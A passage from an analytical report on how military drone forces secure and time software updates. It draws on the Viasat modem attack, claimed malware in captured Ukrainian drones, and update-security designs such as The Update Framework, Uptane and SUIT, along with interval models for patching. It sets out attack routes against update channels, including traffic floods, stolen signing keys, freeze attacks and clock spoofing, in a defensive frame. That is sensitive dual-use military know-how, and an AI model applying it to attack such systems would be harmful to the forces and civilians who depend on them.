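Recovery took from days to more than a month. Viasat says the network was largely stable within hours and fully stable within several days. Viasat repaired some modems over the air, but others could no longer connect to receive a repair, like the Windows computers that CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed in 2024. A factory reset could restore these modems, but Viasat found it quicker to replace them and had shipped nearly 30,000 new ones by 30 March. Thousands of the disabled modems never came back into service.

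The attackers also tried to prevent the recovery by flooding Viasat's servers with more than 100,000 requests in five minutes, so that modems that had dropped off the network could not rejoin it. Similar floods continued for several weeks. Colaluca described both a wiper and a flood of traffic, though early accounts had disagreed about which caused the failure. In 2022 the journalist Andrea Valentino reported that one academic researcher saw "absolutely no empirical evidence" for the flood.

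### Malware in captured drones

Russian units often repair and reprogram Ukrainian FPV drones that jamming has brought down. dev.ua's *Russians complained that captured Ukrainian FPV drones contain computer viruses* quotes a Telegram warning from a Russian project that trains drone pilots, which described three kinds of malware on some of these drones. One damages the USB port of the computer that a technician connects to the drone, and another blocks new firmware from being installed. The third stays hidden until a Russian pilot flies the drone, then lets Ukrainians take control of it or reveals the pilot's location.

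The evidence for the malware is thin. A Forbes analysis, which Euromaidan Press summarised, treats it as real but cites a social media video and a Reddit post about it. Neither report mentions confirmation from a Ukrainian official or an independent examination of a drone. Both sides could also benefit from a false or exaggerated story, since the Russian project could use it to make technicians more careful and Ukraine would gain if Russian units became afraid to reuse its drones. Software that blocks reprogramming is the most plausible of the three claims, since many manufacturers lock their devices in some way.

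Even if all three exist, this is only a related case, because the malware does not spread through updates. It stays in one drone until someone captures it, so it would normally reach one workshop at a time. It could spread further if technicians used the same laptop for captured drones and their own. Malware on the laptop could then alter the firmware that the laptop loads onto every Russian drone in the workshop, which would be an attack on the last stage of the Russian update channel. None of the reports claims that this has happened.

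### Corrupting updates and blocking them

The recorded cases seem to have needed very different amounts of preparation. The SolarWinds intruders spent more than a year inside the company before they released Sunburst, and they had to avoid causing any fault that would lead a developer to look at the build server. The Viasat attackers knew the network well, but Colaluca said part of the attack took little sophistication and somewhat better security routines would probably have reduced its effect. Blocking COS Project's updates seems to have taken little more than a flood of traffic.

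An army that updates often has to expect attacks that merely stop its updates. The harm depends on timing. If the opponent shuts down a distribution server in a quiet week, drones keep flying with their current version, as the converted Mavics presumably did in July 2025. But if the opponent has just moved its jammers to a new band, that version no longer works, and every day the server is down adds a day to the update cycle.

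## How an update channel is protected

Designers have good ways to stop false updates but can do little about blocked ones. The Update Framework, a public design for securing software updates, aims to prevent an attacker from installing anything on a device. According to its specification, whoever controls the device's connection can always stop updates from arriving, but the device should at least detect that it can no longer update.

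Work on the design began in 2009, building on the discovery of security flaws in all the popular programs that install software on Linux computers. Uptane adapts it for vehicles. A third design, SUIT (Software Updates for Internet of Things), comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards. It is meant for small connected devices with little memory, like much of the electronics in an FPV drone. A drone that followed these designs would check an update in roughly the order below.

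### From the signature to the expiry date

For each update, the developer writes and signs a short file describing it, called the *manifest*. *A Manifest Information Model for Firmware Updates in Internet of Things (IoT) Devices* (Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz, 2022) lists what the manifest needs, including the size of the update and a *digest*, a short value calculated from the update's contents. The drone checks the signature, downloads the update, recalculates the digest and rejects the update if the two digests differ. The manifest should also name the type of device, because genuine firmware for one radio can disable another. Ukraine uses so many drone designs that its technicians could install the wrong firmware even with no attacker involved.

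Vision models and frequency tables need the same protection as programs. SUIT allows for this because its manifest can also cover configuration data and keys.

*IoT Firmware Update Architecture* (Moran, 2021) calls an update "authorized remote code execution", meaning that a device runs whatever a trusted developer signs. To catch tampering before signing, Uptane's developers have described how to add in-toto, a system in which everyone who handles the software signs a record of their step. These records would reveal a file that changed between steps. The SolarWinds intruders swapped files during the build itself, so catching them would probably have required a second, separately run build server and a check that both produced the same output.

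The drone checks its software again whenever it starts. A small program called the *bootloader* runs first and starts the firmware only if it is genuine and intact, which catches changes made after installation. In case the check fails, the drone has to store an older working version or be able to fetch a new one. According to Moran, engineers generally leave at least a minimal part of the bootloader unchanged, because a failed update to that part could leave the device unable to recover.

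Developers give each new manifest a higher number than the last, and a drone refuses any update numbered lower than the one it has. This is meant to keep an opponent from installing an old signed version.

This counter does not protect a drone that has fallen behind. A drone that sat in a box with version 3 while developers released versions 4 to 8 would still accept the outdated version 5. An expiry date solves this problem because the drone also refuses expired manifests. Expiry dates also expose a *freeze attack*, in which an attacker keeps resending an old message that no update is available. Moran and colleagues require manifest formats to include the counter but leave the date optional, since a device can use it only if it has a trustworthy clock.

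### Separate keys for separate jobs

To limit what a stolen key can do, The Update Framework divides signing among four roles, each with its own keys:

| Role | What its signature confirms | Where to keep the key |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Which keys the device should trust for every role | Offline |
| Targets | Which update files are genuine | Offline |
| Snapshot | Which versions belong together | Offline |
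| Timestamp | Which snapshot is the latest | Online, on a server that signs automatically |

An *offline* key is one the update server cannot reach, such as a key on a USB stick in a safe. The snapshot stops an attacker from pairing new radio firmware with an old flight controller version that nobody tested with it.

Uptane uses two servers. People with offline keys run the *Image repository*, which holds the approved software. An automated *Director* chooses what each vehicle should install and signs those choices with online keys. A vehicle that performs the full check installs a file only if both servers have signed for it, so an intruder on the Director can choose among genuine files but cannot add a false one.

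Uptane's guidance names the military as an owner that may want control over its own fleet, and describes two arrangements. An army could run the Director and leave the Image repository to the manufacturer. The army would then decide alone what its vehicles install, but an intruder on its Director could order harmful combinations of genuine files. The manufacturer could instead run a second Director whose choices have to match the army's. An intruder on the army's Director could then no longer do this alone, but neither side could update a vehicle without the other.

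SUIT has a simpler version of the same idea, in which the device accepts an update only if both the developer and the operator have signed it. The IESG, which approves IETF standards, approved version 33 of SUIT's manifest format, but *A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026) was still a draft in June 2026, at version 37.

### A fleet that needs two signatures out of three

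Suppose a brigade has 2,000 drones that accept a release only if two of three people have signed it: the lead developer, a tester and an army release officer. Each of the three keeps an offline key in a different place. Every day a server signs a statement naming the latest release, using one online key for both the snapshot and timestamp roles. Five other people hold root keys, and any three of them can replace the other keys. Each release expires after four weeks.

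The number of signatures affects both security and speed. In the table, a thief has a 5% chance of getting each offline key in a given year, and each holder has a 10% chance of being out of reach on a given day.

| Signatures needed | Thief can sign a release, per year | Too few signers available, per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.25% | 19% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.01% | 27% |

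Requiring two of three keys is better than relying on a single key on both counts. The figures are for independent thefts, though, and a thief who broke into an office where all three people worked might take every key at once.

A thief who steals the online key can keep announcing version 7 after version 8 has come out. If the thief also controls the server or the drones' connection, the drones stay on version 7 until it expires, at most four weeks after its release, and then report a problem. The thief cannot add software or bring back version 6. A false statement with a very high number could also make drones reject later genuine ones as out of date. To recover, three root holders sign a new list of trusted keys without the stolen one. The Update Framework has each device delete its stored statements when it receives such a list, so the high number no longer matters.

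A thief needs two signing keys to make a sabotaged vision model look genuine, and the server's online key to announce it. If the thief has all three, every drone that connects will accept the model. The root holders can revoke these keys with a new list, but a drone that already runs the thief's software may ignore it. Uptane therefore recommends updating every vehicle by hand after such a theft. At 20 minutes per drone, ten technicians would need about eight working days to reload all 2,000. If the thief also had three root keys, the brigade could not revoke anything remotely, and The Update Framework's specification calls safe recovery in that case "nearly impossible".

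A captured drone carries only the public keys for checking signatures, so the opponent cannot use it to sign updates for other drones. The opponent does get the software, any secret keys on board and the vision model, which cannot be revoked once copied. Uptane allows the server to encrypt each update separately for each device. If every drone has its own decryption key, the brigade can remove the lost drone from its list without changing the others. If all the drones share one key, the opponent can read every update it intercepts until technicians have replaced that key on the remaining drones. Until the brigade reports the loss, the captured drone may also keep requesting updates, giving the opponent each new version.

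### Jammed links, memory cards and clocks

A drone that missed several updates can skip to the latest one, but it may not recognise the keys used to sign it. The Update Framework therefore keeps every past list of trusted keys available. Enough holders of the old keys and enough holders of the new ones sign each new list, so a drone that has spent three months in storage can follow the lists one by one until it reaches the current keys.

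Updates can also arrive on a memory card. Moran describes bundling the manifest with the firmware for devices without an internet connection. The drone makes the same checks as it would for a download, so the technician who carries the card cannot alter the software unnoticed. But a card that takes five days to reach a unit is useless if the daily statement on it expires after one day. The brigade could let these statements last two weeks, but an attacker who intercepted the cards could then pass off an old release as the latest for up to two weeks.

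Checking an expiry date requires a clock, and many devices set theirs by satellite. Uptane advises against using GPS for this, because attacks that imitate the civilian signal are common. An opponent can set a drone's clock forward so that it treats every update as expired, or set it back so that old updates look current. Uptane limits the second problem by having devices refuse any time earlier than the last one they accepted. Secure time services on the internet are an alternative, but they need the link that the opponent is jamming.

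An onboard clock would be accurate enough, since a typical quartz crystal drifts by less than two seconds a day, or under three minutes in three months of storage. But a cheap flight controller may have no battery to keep its clock running, so it loses the date whenever someone unplugs it. The Update Framework's specification still lists devices with wrong clocks as an open question.

Moran and colleagues suggest displaying the expiry date and asking a person to confirm it, since people usually know what day it is. A technician loading drones by cable could easily do this. This check protects against an intruder on the network, but not against an opponent who holds the drone and can confirm any date.

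An expired manifest should never stop a weapon from working. Under Uptane's guidance, a device still starts its installed software after the manifest expires and only blocks the installation of anything out of date.

### Workshops and unsigned commands

Signature checks can also hinder a unit's own engineers. Ukrainian workshops write custom firmware and load it themselves, and a drone that accepted only firmware signed by its manufacturer would reject their fixes. Volunteers who build drones from hobby parts and open-source autopilots often have no signing system.

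*Delegation*, which Uptane defines as assigning the responsibility for signing to another party, is a middle course. The Update Framework lets the holders of the targets keys authorise another key for certain files only. A workshop's key might cover frequency tables for its own brigade's drones but not vision models, which would match a plan that lets technicians change frequencies without a review. If the opponent captured the workshop's laptop and key, the main key holders could cancel the delegation without replacing their own keys.

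Protecting updates does not protect the command link. ArduPilot and PX4, the best-known open-source autopilots, exchange commands in a format called MAVLink, in which signatures are optional, and many builders leave them off. An opponent who joined such a drone's link could change its settings or give it orders even if its firmware was genuine, much as the Viasat attackers did with modems. Encrypting the link, as early versions of MILELRS did, makes this harder.

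### Going back to an old version in an emergency

Suppose version 8 reaches the brigade's drones on Monday evening, and by Tuesday morning crews find that it keeps losing the video link. They want to go back to version 7, but the drones reject it because it has a lower number, whether it comes from their own technicians or an opponent.

Uptane blocks rollback by default and describes two ways to allow it. A manufacturer could give every version the same number, so that vehicles accept any of them. The guidance advises against this, because an intruder on the Director could then install old versions. It recommends raising the number only when older versions have become dangerous. If version 8 added a feature without closing a security hole, it can share a number with version 7, and crews can switch between them. If version 8 closed a hole, returning to version 7 requires the holders of the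 offline keys to sign it again under a higher number.

When they sign version 8, the key holders could also sign a copy of version 7 with a higher number and lock it away in case the drones need to go back to it. Someone who stole the copy could return drones to version 7, but not to anything older, and only until the copy expired. The next normal release would need a higher number than the copy.

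Old software in a car is dangerous mainly if it has a security hole, but old software in a drone may also be dangerous because the opponent can defeat it. Whether the opponent can do so may change within days. A frequency table that was useless last week may work again once the jammers have moved. It would therefore make sense to let crews reload any signed frequency table and to apply the anti-rollback counters only to firmware and vision models.

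### Signing at the speed of the front

Careful signing takes time. Uptane recommends that a vehicle maker confirm each file's digest with its supplier by a separate route, such as a video call, and then test the update on reserved vehicles before releasing it. If the brigade's signers need one day for their checks, a two-week update cycle becomes about 7% longer. A new frequency table could lose most of its value during that day, since the frequencies in use can change that quickly.

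For small changes, Uptane's Director can use its online key to sign settings for a particular vehicle, without waiting for the people who hold offline keys. An intruder who compromised the Director could sign settings too, so under Uptane's guidance, settings for security-critical components go through the Image repository.

The brigade could divide its updates in the same way, requiring one online signature for a frequency table and two of three offline signatures for a vision model. A thief with the online key could still send a table that cut every drone off from its pilot. Releasing each table in stages would limit that damage and take an hour or two instead of a day.

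A valid signature shows that someone with the key approved the file, but not that they examined it. A release officer rushing to sign three versions a week for a unit under attack may stop reading the test results. Human review similarly became less thorough at the software company where AI tools tripled the number of code changes.

### What armies and manufacturers disclose

Armies publish very little about how their drones check updates. Ukraine's defence ministry has explained how it protects its training footage, but not how a drone verifies a model trained on it. The US presidential memorandum that bars unapproved changes to military AI systems does not prescribe signatures or any other method of preventing them. No outsider has confirmed the Russian volunteers' assurance that their "1001" firmware was clean.

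The Mavic shows why such assurances need testing. The "1001" group installs its own firmware on these drones, so whatever protection DJI built in did not stop people with physical access. Moran and colleagues exclude physical access from the threats their manifest covers, yet both armies in Ukraine capture drones every day.

Independent evidence about the civilian designs is also limited. X41 D-Sec's *Source Code Audit on The Update Framework* (2022) examined the project's Python code and found one medium-severity problem and three low-severity ones. The medium-severity problem was a private key stored in a file that other users of the same computer could read. One of the low-severity problems was that the signatures on the project's own releases added no protection. These are modest faults, but the audit covered only one program, and a drone maker that wrote its own version could make other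 mistakes. The claim that no other vehicle update system has received more public scrutiny than Uptane comes from Uptane itself, and its guidance names no weapon that uses the design.

An army could commission a test without publishing details of the weapon. Independent testers would receive one drone, the online key and some old releases, then try to make the brigade's other drones accept an altered file, an older version and an expired one. They would also measure how long the brigade took to revoke the stolen key on every drone, including drones in storage and in units the opponent was jamming.

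## How often to update

Even with a secure update channel, each release takes testers' and technicians' time and may break something that worked. But a force that updates too rarely keeps flying drones that the opponent can already defeat. The small calculation below compares these drawbacks using illustrative numbers, because no army has published real ones.

### A simple interval model

Suppose a new version of a drone hits its target in 60% of flights (E1 = 0.6) until the opponent has deployed a counter, and in 20% afterwards (E0 = 0.2). The adaptation time L is 42 days and starts again with every version. Each update has a 10% chance (p = 0.1) of a fault that lasts seven days (d = 7). Drones with the fault hit nothing, which lowers the success rate by 0.6 (c = 0.6). If developers release a version every T days, the average success rate is:

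E1 − pdc/T, when T is at most L

E0 + [(E1 − E0)L − pdc]/T, when T is longer than L

In the first case, the drones always stay ahead of the countermeasure, and their only loss is the average loss from a fault, spread over the interval. In the second, they spend L days at the higher rate and the rest of the interval at the lower one.

| Days between updates | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| 7 | 0.54 |
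| 14 | 0.57 |
| 42 | 0.59 |
| 56 | 0.49 |
| 84 | 0.40 |

In this model, the best interval between updates is 42 days, the time the opponent takes to develop a counter. Updating every 14 days gains nothing, because the opponent would not have a counter before day 42, and it causes three times as many faults.

Updating two weeks late lowers the average number of hits per flight by about 0.10, compared with 0.005 for updating two weeks early. Late updates do more harm because each day with a countered version loses 0.4 of a hit per flight, nearly as much as the average update loses to faults in total (pdc = 0.42). Even if every update had a fault, updating every 42 days would still average 0.50 hits per flight.

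The result also depends on the success rate dropping all at once, which is realistic when a jammer starts covering a new band. But a vision model's success rate probably falls gradually, because netting spreads from one tank unit to the next. If the success rate fell steadily from 0.6 to 0.2 over the 42 days, the best interval would be about nine days.

### Starting work after the counter appears

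Updating on day 42 is possible only if the next version is ready when the counter arrives. Developers can prepare a new frequency table in advance, but they cannot collect footage of a disguise the opponent has not yet used. If work starts only after the opponent has adapted, the interval becomes L plus the time the work takes.

If review is the only work involved, a 10-day review, the Pentagon's limit for lawyers reviewing counter-drone weapons, gives an interval of 52 days and an average of about 0.52. With a 180-day review, the average is about 0.27, not much better than never updating. Retraining, testing and loading also take time. If they take two weeks, the average is 0.49 with no review and 0.45 with an additional 10-day review.

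Evidence from computer security also suggests that delay matters more than the number of updates. In *Software Updates Strategies*, Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci (2022) collected public reports on more than 350 hacking campaigns by 86 well-organised groups between 2008 and 2020. For five common programs, including Microsoft Office, they compared which campaigns could have succeeded against a company that installed every new version and against one that updated only after a public database listed a weakness in its current version.

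| Delay before installing | Campaigns that could succeed if the company installs every version | Campaigns that could succeed if it waits for a published weakness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22–58% | not tested |
| One month | 58–64% | 61–67% |
| Three months | 72–75% | 74–76% |
| Seven months | 86–88% | 85–86% |

The figures are ranges because the reports often give only the month of an attack. The low end generally applies if the update came before the attack, and the high end if it came after.

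Over the twelve years, the company that waited for a published weakness installed 44 updates and the one that installed every version with a month's delay installed 357, yet they were about equally exposed. Updating only when necessary is almost as good as always updating, but only if both companies take equally long to install an update. A company that installed every version immediately could have kept its exposure as low as 22%.

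Di Tizio and colleagues also tested a company that pays for early warning of weaknesses. The warning helped slightly when the company took a month to update and not at all when it took longer. Similarly, intelligence about a planned Russian jammer would be of little use to a unit that needs three months to change its radios.

Armies have no public database of the counters their opponents have found. A unit has to notice a counter from its own losses, which takes days for a jammed link but perhaps weeks for a disguise. The study's percentages are also upper limits, because the researchers assumed that every campaign continued until 2020.

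### When the adaptation time is unknown

Developers rarely know how long the opponent will need to adapt. Molloy reports that Ukrainians make major changes to long-range drones every four to six weeks, but that figure doesn't measure how fast Russian forces counter them. The next table keeps the average adaptation time at 42 days and varies only how predictable it is.

| Adaptation time | Best interval | Average at the best interval | Average if updating every 42 days |
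|---|---|---|---|
| Always 42 days | 42 days | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Anywhere from 21 to 63 days, all equally likely | 23 days | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Equally likely to end on any day, 42 days on average | 10 days | 0.51 | 0.44 |

Uncertainty is therefore a good reason to update faster than the opponent usually adapts. It also makes faults matter more. In the last row, if four in ten updates had a fault instead of one in ten, the best interval would rise from 10 days to about 22.

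A force that always updates before the opponent finds a counter never learns how long the opponent needs to find one. If it replaces every version after 10 days and no counter has appeared, it learns only that the opponent needed more than 10 days. Zheng, Shroff and Mohapatra (2016), in *When to Reset Your Keys*, studied this problem for passwords and software patches. Their method starts with the longest interval, because each trial of it also shows how every shorter interval would have done, and drops intervals as evidence accumulates that they are worse. In simulations, it lost less over time than earlier methods that made less use of the information about shorter intervals.

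The method assumes that the opponent's speed does not change over the long run, which is doubtful in a war. It also learns fastest from many separate attacks, and Zheng and colleagues designed it with large websites and their thousands of compromised accounts in mind. A counter to a drone usually works against every drone with the same version, so a 42-day adaptation time would give an army only eight or nine observations a year. An army could still leave a few units on the old version after each update and record when that version stops working, but those units would be less successful in the meantime.

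### Retraining when there is no counter

Vision models also go out of date without any opponent, for instance when snow falls. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, give an upper limit on how many retrainings can be worthwhile in such cases:

number of retrainings ≤ number of periods − √(α/D)

Here α is the cost of retraining once, divided by the cost of getting every prediction wrong for one period. D is the largest difference in error rate between models trained in successive periods and tested on the same data. If retraining costs as much as a month of entirely wrong predictions (α = 1) and one month's data changes the error rate by at most one percentage point (D = 0.01), retraining more than twice a year is never worthwhile. If an opponent's new disguise can change the error rate by 40 points (D = 0.4), the limit rises to ten times a year,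 which hardly restricts an army.

Many systems instead retrain whenever the data seem to have changed. Regol and colleagues found that this leads to far too much retraining when retraining is expensive. Their own method, which forecasts how accurate the old and new models will be, did better on seven datasets. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026), which studies software that detects network intrusions, points out that an alarm can correctly signal a change in the data even when the retrained model is worse than the old one. None of the update policies it compared was best on all three of accuracy, cost and the information required. It also warns that someone who can influence the data behind the alarms could steer which new models go into use. If a drone force retrained automatically after every alarm, an opponent who could trigger alarms would decide when it updated.

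### When each version teaches the opponent something

The interval model assumes that the opponent must develop a new counter from scratch for every version. If part of an old counter still works, an update gains less. For example, if a third of the counter's effect carries over, each new version starts at a success rate of about 0.47 instead of 0.60. Updating is still worthwhile, and the best interval is still the adaptation time.

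Carry-over matters more if the opponent also gets faster. Suppose each release shortens the next adaptation time by 10%, so that the opponent needs 42 days to counter the first version, 38 for the second and 34 for the third. The twelfth version is the first that it can counter within two weeks. Developers who release a version every 14 days reach the twelfth after 154 days, while those who replace each version only when the opponent counters it reach the twelfth after 288 days.

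This calculation assumes that the opponent learns as much from a version it has faced for two weeks as from one it has faced for six. That is plausible when the opponent recovers fallen drones every day and can copy their software. The assumption would be less plausible for an update that changes a radio's band, since knowing the old band helps little in finding the new one.

If carry-over is strong, developers should prepare the next version early, test it, have it signed and hold it back until the current one fails. Air forces already treat wartime reserve modes this way. The drawback is that a vision model held back for six weeks will not have been trained on footage from those weeks.

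### When a fault harms civilians

In the interval model, a fault only makes drones miss, and a better success rate later can make up for that, but destroying more tanks does not make up for attacking ambulances. Suppose a force launches 1,000 drones a day without pilots to confirm the targets, and a faulty version attacks the wrong vehicle in one more flight out of every hundred. That version causes 70 extra wrong attacks in the seven days it is in use. If one update in ten has such a fault, the force can expect about 183 extra wrong attacks a year if it updates every 14 days, 61 if it updates every 42 days, and 30 if it updates every 84 days.

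Updating every 42 days instead of every 14 is an easy decision, because wrong attacks fall by two thirds and the success rate rises slightly. Extending the interval from 42 days to 84 halves the remaining wrong attacks but lowers the success rate from 0.59 to 0.40. No formula can determine how many missed tanks would justify preventing one attack on an ambulance. The force could also update every 42 days and require pilots to confirm targets until each new version has a longer record.

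A longer interval between updates helps only if someone notices the faults, and an autonomous drone may leave no record of what it hit. If every fault lasts until the next version replaces it, the force uses faulty software on a tenth of all days, whatever the interval, and makes about 365 extra wrong attacks a year. In that case, finding faults sooner, or testing longer so that fewer versions have them, would do more good than changing the schedule.

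Another way to avoid faults is to let someone else find them. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, compared the risk of installing a security patch with the risk of waiting. The longer a patch has been in use elsewhere without trouble, the less likely it is to be faulty, while the chance of a break-in grows as attackers learn about the weakness. Leaving out the cost of installation, their rule is to install the patch once:

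chance that the patch is faulty ≤ C × chance of a break-in

C is the cost of a break-in divided by the cost of a faulty patch. Beattie and colleagues examined 112 patches and found that vendors had revised or withdrawn 20 of them, or 18%. Half of the problems came to light within 17.5 days, but a few took much longer, which raised the average to 64 days. They suggested installing patches after either 10 or 30 days, because problems emerged more slowly after those points. They had no general figure for the chance of a break-in and told administrators to estimate it for their own systems.

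Under this rule, the right time to update varies along a front. A brigade whose drones the opponent can already jam should install a fix at once, because it is already suffering the losses the fix is meant to prevent. A brigade in a quiet sector can wait to see how the fix performs there. If a bad version could kill civilians while a countered one only wastes drones, C is well below 1 and even the first brigade may have reason to wait. Beattie and colleagues joked that their advice would work much less well if everyone followed it, since somebody has to go first. An army can choose who goes first by releasing the update in stages.

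### Whether fast updates can make the opponent give up

Both studies take the attackers' behaviour as given. This is reasonable for a company that is one of thousands of targets, but an army's opponent watches that army closely and may change its plans in response. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) analyses a game in which the attacker can respond to the defender. The two compete for control of something, such as a computer. Either can take control at any moment, at a cost, and only by doing so finds out who was in control. Each player's score is the share of time it is in control minus the average cost of its moves.

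Suppose an update costs the defender as much as ten days of control is worth, and a new counter costs the attacker fifteen. If both act at regular intervals with random starting points, neither can do better by changing its own interval when the defender updates every 30 days and the attacker introduces a counter every 45. The defender is then in control two thirds of the time, and the attacker's gains equal its costs. If the defender updates more often than every 30 days, each counter gives the attacker less than 15 days of control on average. Since that is worth less than the counter costs, the attacker does best to stop.

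Updating faster can help here, but it gains nothing in the interval model because the opponent there keeps developing counters whatever they cost. A real army probably falls somewhere in between. It may stop buying antennas for bands that drones abandon within a month, but it could then buy interceptors, which work against drones on any band. The strategy also requires cheap updates, and updates are not cheap if technicians have to reload thousands of stored drones by hand.

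The two models also differ on whether a regular schedule is safe. *FlipIt* assumes an attacker can take control instantly, so one who learns the defender's schedule can strike just after each move and stay in control most of the time. Van Dijk and colleagues recommend random intervals against such an attacker. But *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) proves that regular intervals are a best response when the length of each attack is random and does not depend on the defender's schedule. An opponent who has to develop a new counter after every update resembles the attacker in the 2015 paper, while one with several counters in reserve resembles the attacker in *FlipIt*.

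A brigade that doesn't know which it faces could wait a fixed time after each release and then add a random delay. This did better than purely random timing in van Dijk and colleagues' experiments. For an adaptation time of about 42 days, the brigade might keep each version for at least 28 days and then release the next one on a random day in the following 14.
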